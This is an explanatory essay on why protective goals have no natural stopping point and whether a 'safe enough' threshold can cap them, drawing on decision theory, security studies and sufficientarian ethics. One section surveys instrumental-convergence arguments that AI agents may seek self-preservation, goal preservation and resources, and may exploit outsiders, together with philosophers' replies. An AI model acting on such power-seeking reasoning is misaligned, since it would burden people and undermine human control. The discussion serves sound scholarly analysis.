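# Why protective goals have no natural stopping point, and whether a "safe enough" threshold can cap them

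## What a protective goal is and what would count as enough

A protective goal is the goal of keeping a person or thing from harm. A parent who wants to keep a child alive has one, and so do bodyguards and nuclear regulators. Engineers also build such goals into machines. A Mars rover, for example, may have the goal of never letting its battery run flat. Some risk always remains, so a protector could always do more, yet real protectors do stop. Psychologists, philosophers, economists and safety engineers have each tried to explain why, and have asked whether a standard of "safe enough" can put a principled limit on the goal, particularly when the burden of protection falls on other people.

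Residual risk is the risk that remains after the protective measures taken so far. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft safety standards, treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. When the harm is fixed, as with death, residual risk is simply a probability. According to the guide, all products contain hazards and therefore carry some residual risk, so the common idea that "safe" means protected from every hazard is a misunderstanding. The Health and Safety Executive (1992), Britain's industrial safety regulator, wrote in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* that there is no such thing as "nil risk", since even a person who stays at home may die in a house fire. At the time, a British man of 20 had roughly a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year, and a man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance. Removing any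 single danger would have removed only part of that risk.

A satiation point is a level of protection beyond which the goal itself gives no reason for more. A parent who stops fitting locks because the money has run out, or because the child needs to play outside, has not reached that point, because more safety would still be useful.

An outsider is anyone whom the protection burdens but does not protect. The Health and Safety Executive gave the example of a dam, which puts people nearby at risk while people further away share the benefits. If the dam is meant to protect those distant people from drought, its neighbours are outsiders. In 1963 water overtopped a dam in northern Italy and killed more than 2,000 people. Protection can also shift some of the risk onto a later generation.

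### Hunger and safety

Hunger has a satiation point, beyond which more food does not reduce it further. On the drive-reduction model in the textbook chapter *Human Motivation*, eating reduces the hunger drive until the person feels full, and the hormone leptin then lowers the desire to eat. The effect wears off after a few hours, and another hormone, ghrelin, brings the hunger back.

Eating satisfies hunger, but no comparable event satisfies the need for safety. Woody and Szechtman (2011), in *Adaptation to Potential Threat*, argued that animals and people have a separate motivational system for rare but grave dangers such as predators and disease. They called the behaviour it produces "open-ended" because the environment usually provides no signal that the animal has achieved its goal. An animal that looks around and sees no predator has learned little, since a predator out of view may still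 be close. On their account, the act of checking itself produces an inner feeling of knowing that all is well, and this feeling ends the checking. They suggested that obsessive-compulsive disorder may result when this mechanism fails.

The model is a proposal assembled from research on several species and from neuroanatomy. If it is right, it explains how an animal can stop taking precautions even though the goal has no satiation point. The feeling that makes the animal stop comes from having taken precautions, and the danger may be just as great as before. Animals also have a reason outside the goal to stop, because spending too long assessing threats leaves them less time to eat.

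Computer science has a more exact version of the contrast. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) modelled the run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and distinguished two kinds of property. A safety property holds if some "bad thing" never happens. A liveness property holds if some "good thing" eventually happens, such as the program finishing. Formally, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation could satisfy it. A violation therefore occurs at an identifiable moment and, as Lamport notes in *Liveness*, can be detected from a finite portion of the run. But as long as the bad thing could still happen at the next step, no finite stretch of good behaviour proves that it never will. A program that only has to finish, by contrast, has met its goal once it halts.

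"Safety" is a technical term in this literature and also covers goals that involve no danger, such as serving requests in the order they arrive. Keeping a child alive has the same structure, because one day can be enough to show that the goal has failed, while even ten healthy years don't show that it has succeeded for good.

Designers of artificial agents make a related distinction between achievement goals, which an agent drops once it has reached them, and maintenance goals, which it has to keep satisfying. *Estimating the Progress of Maintenance Goals* (Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith, 2015) gives the example of a Mars rover that must keep its battery charge at 30% or more while it explores a rock and a canyon. The goal ends when the rover has explored both places, because it is then no longer relevant, but it is never complete in the way an achievement goal can be.

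A goal that never finishes can still have a level that counts as enough. With its battery at 80%, the rover satisfies its condition, and if its designers have programmed it only to react to violations, it has nothing more to do for the moment. But the goal becomes open-ended again once the agent has to anticipate what might go wrong. A rover instructed to prevent future violations may drive more slowly or give up some scientific targets to save power. Thangarajah and colleagues also consider a second maintenance goal, which is to keep enough computer memory free for the recharging process.

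### Holding the goal categorically

To hold a protective goal categorically is to refuse to trade it for lesser goods such as money or convenience. Many people appear to hold the protection of close family in this way, though the survey evidence is only suggestive. In *Fundamental social motives measured across forty-two cultures in two waves*, Pick, Ko and colleagues (2022) gave 15,915 people a questionnaire about their motives, which included an item for parents on how often they think about preventing bad things from happening to their children. In the first wave, the average score for care of family was 5.57 in Australia, against 4.20 for self-protection; in China the figures were 5.90 and 5.15. The participants were convenience samples and mostly young. *Family Matters*, which used data from 27 societies, likewise found that people generally put family motives first. Ratings of how much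 people care about their families do not show what they would refuse to give up for them.

Research on refusal itself has mostly used other subjects. Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, described absolute values that people resist trading off against other values, particularly economic ones. They theorised that such values express rules about actions, whatever the consequences, and that people who hold them will therefore be insensitive to quantity, seeing a small violation as about as bad as a large one. Lim and Baron give the example of someone who, asked how many animal species people should allow to go extinct each year, answers none, under any circumstances. A related term is "sacred value", which Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues define by quoting the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-workers: a value that a community treats as infinitely significant and refuses to compare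 with ordinary values.

A guardian who is insensitive to quantity might find it as urgent to halve a risk of 1 in a million as to halve a risk of 1 in 1,000, although the second does a thousand times as much good. But this insensitivity is less firmly established than the theory implies. *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?* measured preferences in two ways. One design replicated the earlier results, but in the other, people with protected values were more sensitive to quantity than people without them.

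What the guardian refuses to trade is also ambiguous. It could be the child's life, or any reduction, however small, in the probability of the child's death. A parent can sincerely say that no sum of money would buy the child's life and still drive the child to the cinema, which adds a small risk of death for the sake of a film. Philosophers say that one consideration has lexical priority over another when no amount of the second outweighs any amount of the first. *Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) gives the example that nobody should sacrifice a person's life for the trivial pleasures of others, however many would benefit. It defends such rankings against critics who think they lead to unacceptable decisions once outcomes are uncertain.

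### Three ways to push protection further

A protector who wants more safety can lower the residual risk directly, widen the buffers, or take more control over the sources of threat. For example, the parent of a child who lives beside a busy road can lower the risk directly by teaching the child to look both ways. The parent can also create a buffer by forbidding play within fifty metres of the kerb, or control the source of the threat by getting the council to close the road.

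The three overlap, since a good buffer also lowers the risk, but each gives the protector a separate reason to continue. Buffers guard against errors in the estimate of the risk. Woody and Szechtman point out that rare, high-impact events are hard to learn about from experience, and that an organism needs a robust strategy that favours precaution where knowledge is uncertain and mistakes are damaging. So a protector who has brought the estimated risk very low can still doubt the estimate and add a margin. The rover's 30% reserve is such a margin, but the idea of a margin doesn't set its size at 30%, since a 40% reserve would let the rover survive a worse surprise.

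Control over the source is often the most effective of the three. ISO/IEC rank "inherently safe design", which removes or reduces a hazard by changing the product itself, ahead of guards and protective devices, and rank information for users last. They reason that measures built into the product are likely to remain effective, whereas even well-designed guards can fail and users may not follow instructions. Outside a factory, though, the source of the threat is often somebody else's activity. A parent can teach a child about traffic in an afternoon, but closing the road would burden outsiders, namely every driver who used it.

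### Three claims about endless protection

People who say that protection has no end may mean that the goal has no upper bound, that it has a bound nobody reaches, or that it is worth pursuing at any cost. These claims are easy to confuse, but they have different consequences.

A goal has no upper bound if the good it seeks can increase without limit. Wealth is an example, since one can always add another pound. Protection measured by the remaining risk has a bound, because a probability cannot fall below zero. If a child faces a risk of 1 in 1,000, a guardian can remove at most that 1 in 1,000, however many measures they take. Protection does become unbounded if the protector measures success by the means, such as the size of a food store or the number of potential enemies under watch, or if the goal is to add as many years as possible to a life with no fixed maximum length.

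The remaining possibility is that the bound exists, at zero risk, but can't be reached. If every measure removes only part of the remaining risk, the risk keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. A public example is Vision Zero, Sweden's road safety policy, which holds that any death or serious injury in traffic is unacceptable. Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues report in *The Vision Zero handbook* that Sweden has not yet reached a safe road system, though deaths and severe injuries have fallen substantially. In *Rational Policy Goals*, Rosencrantz found several problems with this utopian goal but concluded that it is rational because it guides action. The goal counts casualties, however, and a small town may well have none in a year even though its risk was above zero.

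Whether a protective goal has a limit does not determine how much the protector would give up for it. Someone can want wealth without limit and still turn down a well-paid job that would ruin their weekends. The person in Lim and Baron's illustration has a goal with a definite limit, no extinctions, and wants to do everything possible to reach it. In ordinary life, people accept some risk to themselves for the sake of other things. The Health and Safety Executive observed that more than 5,000 road deaths a year did not keep the British off the roads, and that a woman who wants a child will not change her mind on learning that her chance of dying as a result is of the order of 1 in 10,000.

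A goal that can never be fully met does not push a protector very far when each measure reduces risk less than the one before, because other things may come to matter more. Protection escalates without limit when the protector also refuses to weigh the downsides of its measures, since any further reduction in risk, however small, is then reason enough to act.

### Outcome thresholds and probability thresholds

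A sufficiency threshold is a level at which someone counts as having enough of a good. It is an obvious way to give a protective goal the stopping point it seems to lack, but a threshold for safety can apply to two different things.

An outcome threshold concerns how well someone actually fares. For example, a person who is full after dinner has eaten enough, and anyone can check by asking them. A probability threshold is a level of residual risk below which a harm no longer counts, or counts as tolerable. Lightning is the usual example. The Health and Safety Executive put the chance that it will kill a given person at 1 in 10 million a year, and noted that people treat this risk as negligible apart from taking certain simple precautions.

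A child can meet either threshold without meeting the other. A child who runs across a motorway and arrives unhurt has met the outcome threshold of being alive and well, but nobody would call the risk acceptable. Conversely, the risk to a child killed by lightning may have been below the probability threshold that same morning. A guardian has to choose measures before the outcome is known, and those measures change its probability. "Alive at the end of the year" is therefore a clear standard for judging how things went, but it doesn't specify how sure of that outcome the guardian should try to be.

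Safety engineers define safety by a threshold. An ISO/IEC guide defines it as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Safety in this sense has a satiation point, but that point can move, because the guide calls for reviewing the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes further improvement economically feasible.

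### The guardian example

Suppose a guardian's child has a 1 in 1,000 risk of dying each year. The guardian can add protective measures one at a time, each of which halves the remaining risk and costs £100 a year. After *n* measures, the yearly risk is 0.001 ÷ 2ⁿ and the yearly cost is £100 × *n*.

| Measures | Yearly risk of death | Yearly cost | Expected deaths a year among a million such children |
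|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | £0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | £100 | 500 |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | £200 | 250 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | £300 | 125 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024,000 | £1,000 | about 1 |

The numbers are invented, and the example is simpler than real life because the guardian knows the risk exactly, never runs out of measures, and has only one harm to worry about. But it keeps the pattern that makes protection hard to finish. Each measure costs the same but helps less than the one before. Among a million such children, the first measure would prevent 500 deaths a year and the tenth about one. Every measure lowers the risk, but it never reaches zero. Where the guardian stops will depend on what a given reduction in the child's risk is worth compared with £100, which the example doesn't specify.

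It also doesn't specify who pays. In the simplest version, the guardian does. If the next measure is to close the street to traffic, the child's risk still halves, but the neighbours pay the £100.

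## Decision theory: where a reason to stop comes from

Diminishing returns alone don't give a protector a reason to stop, though people often cite them as the explanation. In the guardian example, a fiftieth measure would still remove a yearly risk of roughly one in a million million million, so a guardian who cares only about the child's risk has a reason to add it, and then the fifty-first. The guardian stops only if something else matters too, such as the £100.

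### Solving the guardian example

Suppose the guardian values avoiding the child's death at £2 million. This figure is a rate of exchange for small changes in risk, not a price at which the guardian would sell the child. At this rate, the guardian would pay up to £1,000 a year to remove a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000. The first five measures are then worth £1,000, £500, £250, £125 and £62.50 a year.

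| Measure | Yearly risk afterwards | Worth to the guardian | Worth buying at £100? | Worth buying at £10? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | £1,000 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 1 in 4,000 | £500 | yes | yes |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | £250 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 1 in 16,000 | £125 | yes | yes |
| 5 | 1 in 32,000 | £62.50 | no | yes |
| 6 | 1 in 64,000 | £31.25 | no | yes |
| 7 | 1 in 128,000 | £15.63 | no | yes |
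| 8 | 1 in 256,000 | £7.81 | no | no |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024,000 | £1.95 | no | no |

At £100 each, the guardian buys four measures and stops at a risk of 1 in 16,000. The goal is still not satiated, because the guardian would pay up to £125 a year to eliminate the remaining risk, but the fifth measure removes only half of it.

The general rule is to add the next measure, number *n*, as long as

V × (pₙ₋₁ − pₙ) > C × [(1 − s) + w × s]

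The left side is the benefit. V is the value of avoiding the harm, here £2 million, and the bracket is how much the measure reduces the risk. Diminishing returns affect only this bracket. On the right, C is the full cost of the measure, s is the share of it that outsiders bear, and w is the weight the guardian gives to a pound of outsiders' money compared with a pound of the guardian's own. That weight is 0 for a guardian who ignores outsiders and 1 for one who treats their costs as personal ones.

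When each measure halves the risk, the guardian buys the largest whole number of measures below log₂(V × p₀ ÷ K), where p₀ is the starting risk and K is the whole right-hand side. In the basic case this is log₂(20), or about 4.3, which gives four measures. Doubling the value of the child's life adds only one measure. A guardian who valued it at £2 billion, a thousand times as much, would buy fourteen. So even a very strong protective goal need not escalate far, provided its strength is finite and each further measure costs as much as the last.

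The guardian has a reason to stop only if the benefit of another measure falls below its cost. Shrinking benefits don't guarantee this, because costs can shrink equally fast. Suppose the first measure is worth £1,000 and costs £100, and each later one has half the benefit and half the cost of the one before. Every measure is then worth ten times its cost, so the guardian never has a reason to stop, although the total bill never reaches £200.

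### When outsiders pay

If outsiders pay 90% of the cost and the guardian ignores their share, each measure costs the guardian only £10, so the guardian buys seven and stops at a risk of 1 in 128,000. The three extra measures reduce the expected harm by about £109 a year but cost £300, of which outsiders pay £270 and the guardian pays £30. The guardian therefore gains about £79. This is overprotection even by the guardian's own valuation of the child's life, though the guardian has made no arithmetic mistake and has no unusual fear of danger.

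Shifting 90% of the cost to outsiders has the same effect on the stopping point as valuing the child's life ten times as highly. An observer who saw only the seven measures could not tell whether the guardian was exceptionally devoted or was spending other people's money. If outsiders bear the whole cost and the guardian ignores them, the right-hand side of the rule falls to zero and the guardian never stops, even while placing an ordinary, finite value on the child's life.

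The earlier limit can return if someone makes the guardian pay, for example by requiring compensation for the neighbours, or if the guardian cares about the neighbours' losses. If the guardian gives those losses half the weight of its own, each measure counts as costing £55, and the guardian stops after five measures. If it gives them full weight, it stops after four, as it would if it bore the whole cost itself.

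### Infinite weight, lexical priority and fixed limits

If the harm has infinite weight, the left side of the rule is infinite for every measure, however little risk it removes. No finite cost can exceed it, so the guardian never stops. Expected loss also no longer gives the guardian a reason to prefer the safer option, because a 1 in 1,000 risk of an infinite loss and a 1 in 2,000 risk both have an infinite expected loss.

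Lexical priority avoids this difficulty. The guardian compares options by risk first and considers their burdens only to break a tie. But each measure in the example lowers the risk, so there is never a tie and the burdens don't matter. The guardian would impose any burden on a neighbour to remove one chance of harm in a million million million.

A guardian of this kind still has to choose between safety products if money is limited. With £100 to spend on either a window lock or a smoke alarm, the guardian will buy whichever reduces the child's risk more, and will buy the other as soon as more money arrives. The guardian turns down many products because the money would do more for the child's safety elsewhere, though from outside this can look like moderation.

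A probability threshold does give this guardian a place to stop. If a yearly risk below 1 in a million counts as enough, the guardian needs ten measures, because nine only reduce the risk to 1 in 512,000. But a guardian who weighed costs would have stopped at four. Each year, the six additional measures cost £600 and reduce the expected harm by about £123. To justify the tenth measure by weighing costs, the guardian would have to value the child's life at more than £102 million.

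A threshold can also be too lax. If it is set at 1 in 5,000, the guardian stops after three measures and forgoes a fourth that is worth £125 and costs £100. A strict threshold may not protect outsiders either. The guardian who shifts 90% of the cost to them stops after seven measures anyway, so a cap of 1 in a million has no effect. If the guardian must instead reach that figure, outsiders pay £900 rather than £630.

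### Baldwin on how much security is enough

Scholars of international relations have had a similar argument about states. *The concept of security* (Baldwin, 1997) defines security as a low probability of damage to acquired values, the things a person or state already has and wants to keep. Baldwin adapted the definition from the political scientist Arnold Wolfers, who had written of an absence of threats. Baldwin's wording covers cases in which the threat stays the same but damage becomes less likely, as when a building code protects buildings against earthquakes.

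Baldwin argued that because absolute security is unattainable, everyone has to ask how much is enough. He distinguished three ways of valuing security relative to other goals.

The prime-value approach puts security first because people need it to enjoy anything else. This is lexical priority, in the terms of the guardian example. The classic argument for it is Thomas Hobbes's description of life without security as nasty and short. Baldwin replied that the same argument would put breathable air, drinking water or salt first. People need some of each, but it doesn't follow that more is always worth having. He added that the approach gives no reason to limit spending on security when complete security is out of reach.

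The core-value approach treats security as one of several important values. This allows some trade-offs, but Baldwin saw the same problem here. If core values always outrank the rest, nobody can justify spending anything on a value outside the core.

Baldwin preferred the marginal-value approach, which values additional security according to how much someone already has. A glass of water is worth a lot to someone stranded in a desert but nothing to someone drowning in a lake. Under this approach, a rational policymaker spends on security only while the next unit of resources does more good there than elsewhere. The guardian stopped after four measures because of this rule.

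He also offered evidence from behaviour. Prehistoric people left their caves to look for food, water or adventure, and settlers often passed over secure mountain tops for lower ground with better supplies. But food and water also keep people alive, so someone who leaves a cave to find them may only be exchanging one risk of death for another, as the lexical guardian does in choosing between a lock and a smoke alarm. Adventure is better evidence because it offers no safety in return.

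The marginal rule gives a method for deciding how much protection is enough, but not the amount itself. The political scientist Barry Buzan had called the question of how much security is enough objectively unanswerable, and Baldwin replied that economists deal with such questions all the time when they allocate scarce resources. But they need to know what the protected thing is worth, and the rule doesn't supply that value. It therefore can't show that someone who refuses on principle to put a finite value on a life is mistaken. The rule also compares uses of the decision-maker's own resources, so it can lead to too much protection when someone else provides the resources. Baldwin noted Wolfers's view that security policy is open to moral judgement because it sacrifices other values.

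### The objection that protection can backfire

In the example so far, every measure has made the child safer, but many real measures also create dangers. A window lock that keeps out a burglar can trap a child in a fire. If adding protection eventually creates more danger than it removes, some level of protection minimises the risk, and even a guardian who cares only about the child's safety should stop there. This is the best objection to the claim that protective goals have no natural stopping point.

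To test it, suppose each of the guardian's measures still halves the original risk but also adds a 10-in-a-million yearly risk of death.

| Measures | Original risk, per million | Added risk, per million | Total, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 62.5 | 40 | 102.5 |
| 5 | 31.3 | 50 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 15.6 | 60 | 75.6 |
| 7 | 7.8 | 70 | 77.8 |

The total risk of death is lowest with six measures, at about 1 in 13,200. A seventh would prevent 7.8 deaths per million but cause 10. The lexical guardian, whom no cost could stop before, therefore stops at six. The guardian who weighs costs and pays them in full still buys four measures, even though the added risk makes each one worth £20 less at £2 million a life.

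But the lexical guardian has only stopped adding measures of this kind. Of the 75.6 deaths per million that remain, 60 come from the measures, and the guardian has as much reason to reduce those as the deaths from the original danger. Suppose the guardian finds window locks that open from the inside and similar improvements to the other measures, together halving the added risk. The total with six measures falls to 45.6 per million. A seventh measure would now remove 7.8 and add only 5, so it becomes worthwhile and lowers the total to 42.8. If the guardian could halve the added risk once more, an eighth measure would become worthwhile too.

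When a measure backfires, the goal therefore shifts to reducing the new risk. The level of protection that minimises risk depends on which measures are available, so it changes when someone invents a better lock. The guardian could reach a final stopping point if every possible change, including the removal of an old measure, added at least as much risk as it took away. Even then, the guardian would prefer a lower risk but have no way to achieve it, which is different from being satisfied with the current risk. The backfire objection does refute the cruder claim that more protection always means more safety.

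Sometimes the new danger comes from other people's reactions. Baldwin observed that a high fence, a fierce dog and a big gun may protect a household from its neighbours in the short run, although befriending them may work better in the long run. He also discussed the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave other states less safe. If those states arm in response, the first may end up worse off than before.

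In such cases, the household can try to lower its risk either by befriending the neighbours, which does them no harm, or by making them incapable of retaliating. A protector who cares only about risk will choose whichever lowers it more. The possibility of backfire therefore gives outsiders some protection, but only as long as they can hit back.

### The argument that any goal gives reason to gain resources

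A guardian with more money can buy more safety measures, and one with authority over the street can close it. This suggests that a protective goal also gives a guardian a reason to acquire wealth and power. Bostrom (2012) made this point about goals in general in *The Superintelligent Will*, building on two papers by Stephen Omohundro, who had argued that advanced AI systems would show certain "basic drives" unless someone explicitly counteracted them.

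Bostrom called his version the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His list includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources.

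A protective goal fits the list easily. A guardian who dies or stops caring will no longer protect the child. Better information helps the guardian spot dangers, and better technology makes locks cheaper and more effective.

Bostrom illustrated resource acquisition with a protective goal. He imagined a superintelligence, an artificial agent far more capable than any human, that cares only about one small region of space, such as its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to compute better plans for the region and build ever stronger defences around it. Because improving technology would keep making resources easier to acquire, he thought this might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. This is the case in which each measure takes half as much to carry out as the last.

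He made the same point about an agent with a task that seems quick to finish, making 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, then check again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent continues as long as no alternative has a higher expected value.

Bostrom allowed that an agent without easy ways of acquiring resources may not find the investment worthwhile, and that agents with powerful rivals face strategic complications nobody fully understood. His strongest claims concern a "singleton", an agent with no serious rival. Even a singleton might hold back from a technology if it anticipates that the technology could backfire by threatening its own stability.

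A mathematical model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares shows what this could mean for outsiders. According to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the model divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a separate utility for the state of each one. The agent tries to maximise the sum of these utilities. If it is indifferent to a region, it will take the region's resources whenever it can use the net gain elsewhere. If the region's best and worst states differ in value to the agent by at most *c*, it will still take the resources once the gain elsewhere exceeds *c*. An agent that cares about outsiders to a limited degree therefore needs a larger gain before it will exploit them, but it may still do so.

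If a protective goal has finite value, though, the possible gain from further protection is limited. After four measures, the guardian's remaining expected loss is £125 a year, so no further protection can be worth more than that. If the guardian values the neighbours' use of the street at £200 a year, no reduction in the child's risk can justify taking it away. This limit disappears if the child's safety has lexical priority, because any reduction in risk then outweighs any loss to the neighbours.

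### Replies from philosophers

Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that a thing can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but trying to become one would take more time than it's worth and might fail. The thesis therefore needs claims about the drawbacks of pursuing a thing and the alternatives to it, as well as the benefits of having it.

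Gallow also tests the thesis formally by asking which choices an agent with randomly chosen desires would be more likely to make than chance would predict. The results show a bias towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires and keep more options open later, but no general bias towards survival or resources. The result about preserving desires is disputed, because *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss et al., 2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. But these findings are about an agent whose goals are unknown. When the goal is to keep a child alive, we already know that locks and money would help, and the remaining question is what has to be given up for them.

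In another reply, *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with some alternative. Having enormous resources rather than none helps with almost any goal. That is harmless if the agent can also choose a moderate amount, and for many goals a moderate amount does just as well. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

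Protection seems different from buying gum. In the guardian example, the child is at lower risk with a budget of £1,000 than with £400, and a larger budget would lower the risk again. Even the gum example works only if we ignore very small probabilities, such as the chance that the buyer drops the dollar on the way to the shop. If any risk below 1 in 10,000 counted as safe enough, £400 would achieve the guardian's goal as fully as £1 million, and Sharadin's reply would apply. Sharadin also thinks that any reasons to acquire extreme resources are probably very weak, which is reassuring only if the agent has other reasons not to acquire them.

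In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that agents usually do have reasons to stop. Money would help him with many of his goals, for example, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. He separates three claims: that power would help agents achieve many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He argues that the leading arguments for the third claim don't establish it.

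He reports asking GPT-4o, a language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. One answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a capable agent would do, but it illustrates his point that an agent may understand a narrowly worded goal as one among several.

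As the bank example shows, most protectors stop because they weigh protection against their other goals, and so will not sacrifice all of those goals to it. A guardian who gives the child's safety lexical priority may also value fairness and the neighbours' comfort, but those values affect the decision only when two options are equally safe. The agents to worry about are therefore those that rank safety this way and those that care about nothing else.

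Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models agents that maximise expected utility in finite decision trees, and finds some truth in the thesis that power is useful whatever one's final goals are. But the thesis often predicts little, because without knowing an agent's goals one frequently can't say which of two options gives it more power. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A parent has no such chance, but a protector that did could make outsiders bear nearly all the burden of its measures and would have little to fear from their retaliation, so any limit on those measures would depend on how much weight it gave to outsiders' losses.

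## Sufficientarian ethics: what a threshold of "enough" caps

Once protecting a child burdens the neighbours, the guardian has to ask how much protection one person can fairly claim from others. Sufficientarians hold that justice requires everyone to have enough of certain goods. Timmer (2021), in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, lists safety among them, along with healthcare and education. If some level of safety is enough, a person's claim to more might end there.

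The best-known statement of the view is Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), which argues that what matters morally is whether each person has enough, and that if everyone did, it would not matter whether some had more than others. Frankfurt was writing about money, and he thought people have enough when they are content, or could reasonably be content, with what they have. In a passage quoted in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism* (Shields, 2012), he adds that "enough" means meeting a standard, not reaching a limit. People with enough money may still be unhappy, but they can't reasonably blame a lack of money. By the same test, a child is safe enough when nobody could reasonably blame a lack of safety for what is wrong in the child's life, though more safety might still be an improvement.

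In *Equality, Priority, and Compassion* (2003), Roger Crisp sets the threshold differently, at the point where an impartial spectator would no longer feel compassion for a person. Only people below that point have a special claim, and their claims have absolute priority. He was arguing against prioritarians, who think that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Knight's *Enough Is Too Much* quotes Crisp's complaint that such a view would allow huge losses for the worst off in order to give tiny benefits to very well-off people, if enough well-off people benefited.

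Crisp's threshold can protect outsiders. Suppose 10,000 safe and comfortable households want the council to send lorries past a school in a poor district to make their own streets slightly safer. If the schoolchildren are below the threshold and the households above it, no number of households could justify the diversion.

### What each thesis does to a claim

In *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), Paula Casal separated two claims that sufficientarians tend to make together. Her positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain threshold, free from deprivation. Her negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements do not apply above that threshold. Shields proposes replacing the negative thesis with a "shift thesis", the claim that once people have enough, the weight of our reasons to benefit them further begins to change at a different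 rate.

To see how these differ, suppose the child in the guardian example counts as safe enough after four measures, at a yearly risk of 1 in 16,000. The guardian now wants the neighbours to contribute to a fifth measure, worth £62.50 a year as before.

The positive thesis alone doesn't cap protection. It gives everyone a strong reason to help the child reach the threshold, but it has no bearing on the fifth measure, so the guardian can accept the thesis and still argue for that measure just as strongly.

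The shift thesis can weaken the claim. If crossing the line halves its weight, the fifth measure counts for only £31.25. That no longer justifies imposing a burden of £50 on the neighbours, but it still justifies £20, and a sixth measure would justify a smaller burden again. Shields requires even less than halving, because his thesis is satisfied if the weight merely starts to fall faster at the line. Protection then continues as long as someone can find cheap enough ways to provide it.

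The negative thesis caps the claim only in some versions. Casal described it as rejecting egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning above the threshold. A guardian who accepts that can no longer justify the fifth measure by arguing that the child is worse off than the neighbours' children, but can still argue that it does more good than harm. According to Knight, even Frankfurt's doctrine leaves room for other goals, such as maximising total utility, once people have enough.

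Robert Huseby's stricter version sets a level of well-being above which concerns of justice do not arise at all, as Hickey (2023) reports in *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*. If the child is above that level, the guardian has no claim of justice to the fifth measure, however useful it would be. But Huseby's level may be much higher than the one it is especially important for people to reach, so the child could be entitled to several more measures before the claim ends.

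Even Huseby's version caps only what the guardian can demand from others. The guardian may still want the fifth measure and pay for it alone. And if the neighbours are also above the level, they have no complaint of justice about being made to pay. Protecting them requires another principle, for example that nobody may take people's money without their consent.

### Satiable principles

Timmer defends thresholds by arguing that some goals can be met completely, an idea he traces to the philosopher Joseph Raz. The principle that people should be free from deprivation is satiable, because once someone is free from deprivation, it adds nothing to say that they are extremely free from it. Basing a threshold on such a principle gives a reason for where it is set.

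Whether protection is satiable in this sense depends on how the guardian describes the goal. If the goal is for a child to be able to walk to school without fear, it is fully met once the child can do so. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum's list of central human capabilities includes being able to live to the end of a life of normal length. A guardian who adopts this standard has a limited goal, but nobody can guarantee a normal lifespan in advance, and the guardian can always make one slightly more likely.

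A second article by Timmer, *Thresholds in Distributive Justice* (2021), describes two ways Shields thinks a shift can happen. In the first, a reason is fully satisfied. Lifting someone out of poverty, for example, satisfies one reason for helping them, though others may remain. Helping someone walk to school without fear would satisfy a reason of the same kind.

The other possibility involves two reasons for benefiting the same person. The first loses weight as the person gains more, while the second keeps the same weight and eventually outweighs the first. For the child, the first might be safety and the second time to play outdoors. Once play outweighs safety, a guardian who wants to benefit the child should let the child go out. This limits protection even if no outsider is involved, but the limit comes from weighing safety against play, and it moves whenever either becomes more valuable.

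Nussbaum's list of capabilities includes play as well as life and bodily health, and she holds that falling below the threshold for any one of them is a failure of basic justice, however well the person does on the others. A parent who never lets a child out therefore fails the child even if the child is perfectly safe. But Nussbaum treats the capabilities as incommensurable, so, as Timmer points out, her view gives no rule for choosing between two people who are each below a different threshold. It also gives no rule for choosing between safety and play when one child cannot have enough of both.

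### Adding an upper limit

Limitarians, named by the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, hold that people can also have too much, and that keeping resources above some ceiling is wrong. Hickey argues that sufficientarians have good reasons to accept a ceiling as well as a floor. People can demand resources as a right up to the floor. Between the floor and the ceiling, they may keep what they have but can't demand it, and above the ceiling they must give up the excess.

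In Hickey's example, ten people share 30 units of a resource and each is entitled to 2. Nobody can fairly hold more than 12, because the other nine are entitled to 18 in total. If the units are hours of a crossing guard's time, one family can have at most 12 of them, however anxious it is about its child.

This ceiling limits the means of protection, so a family that already has its full 12 hours of the guard's time still has reason to reduce the risk in other ways. This kind of cap may be more useful to outsiders because it depends on what they need, and the guardian cannot raise it by discovering a new danger.

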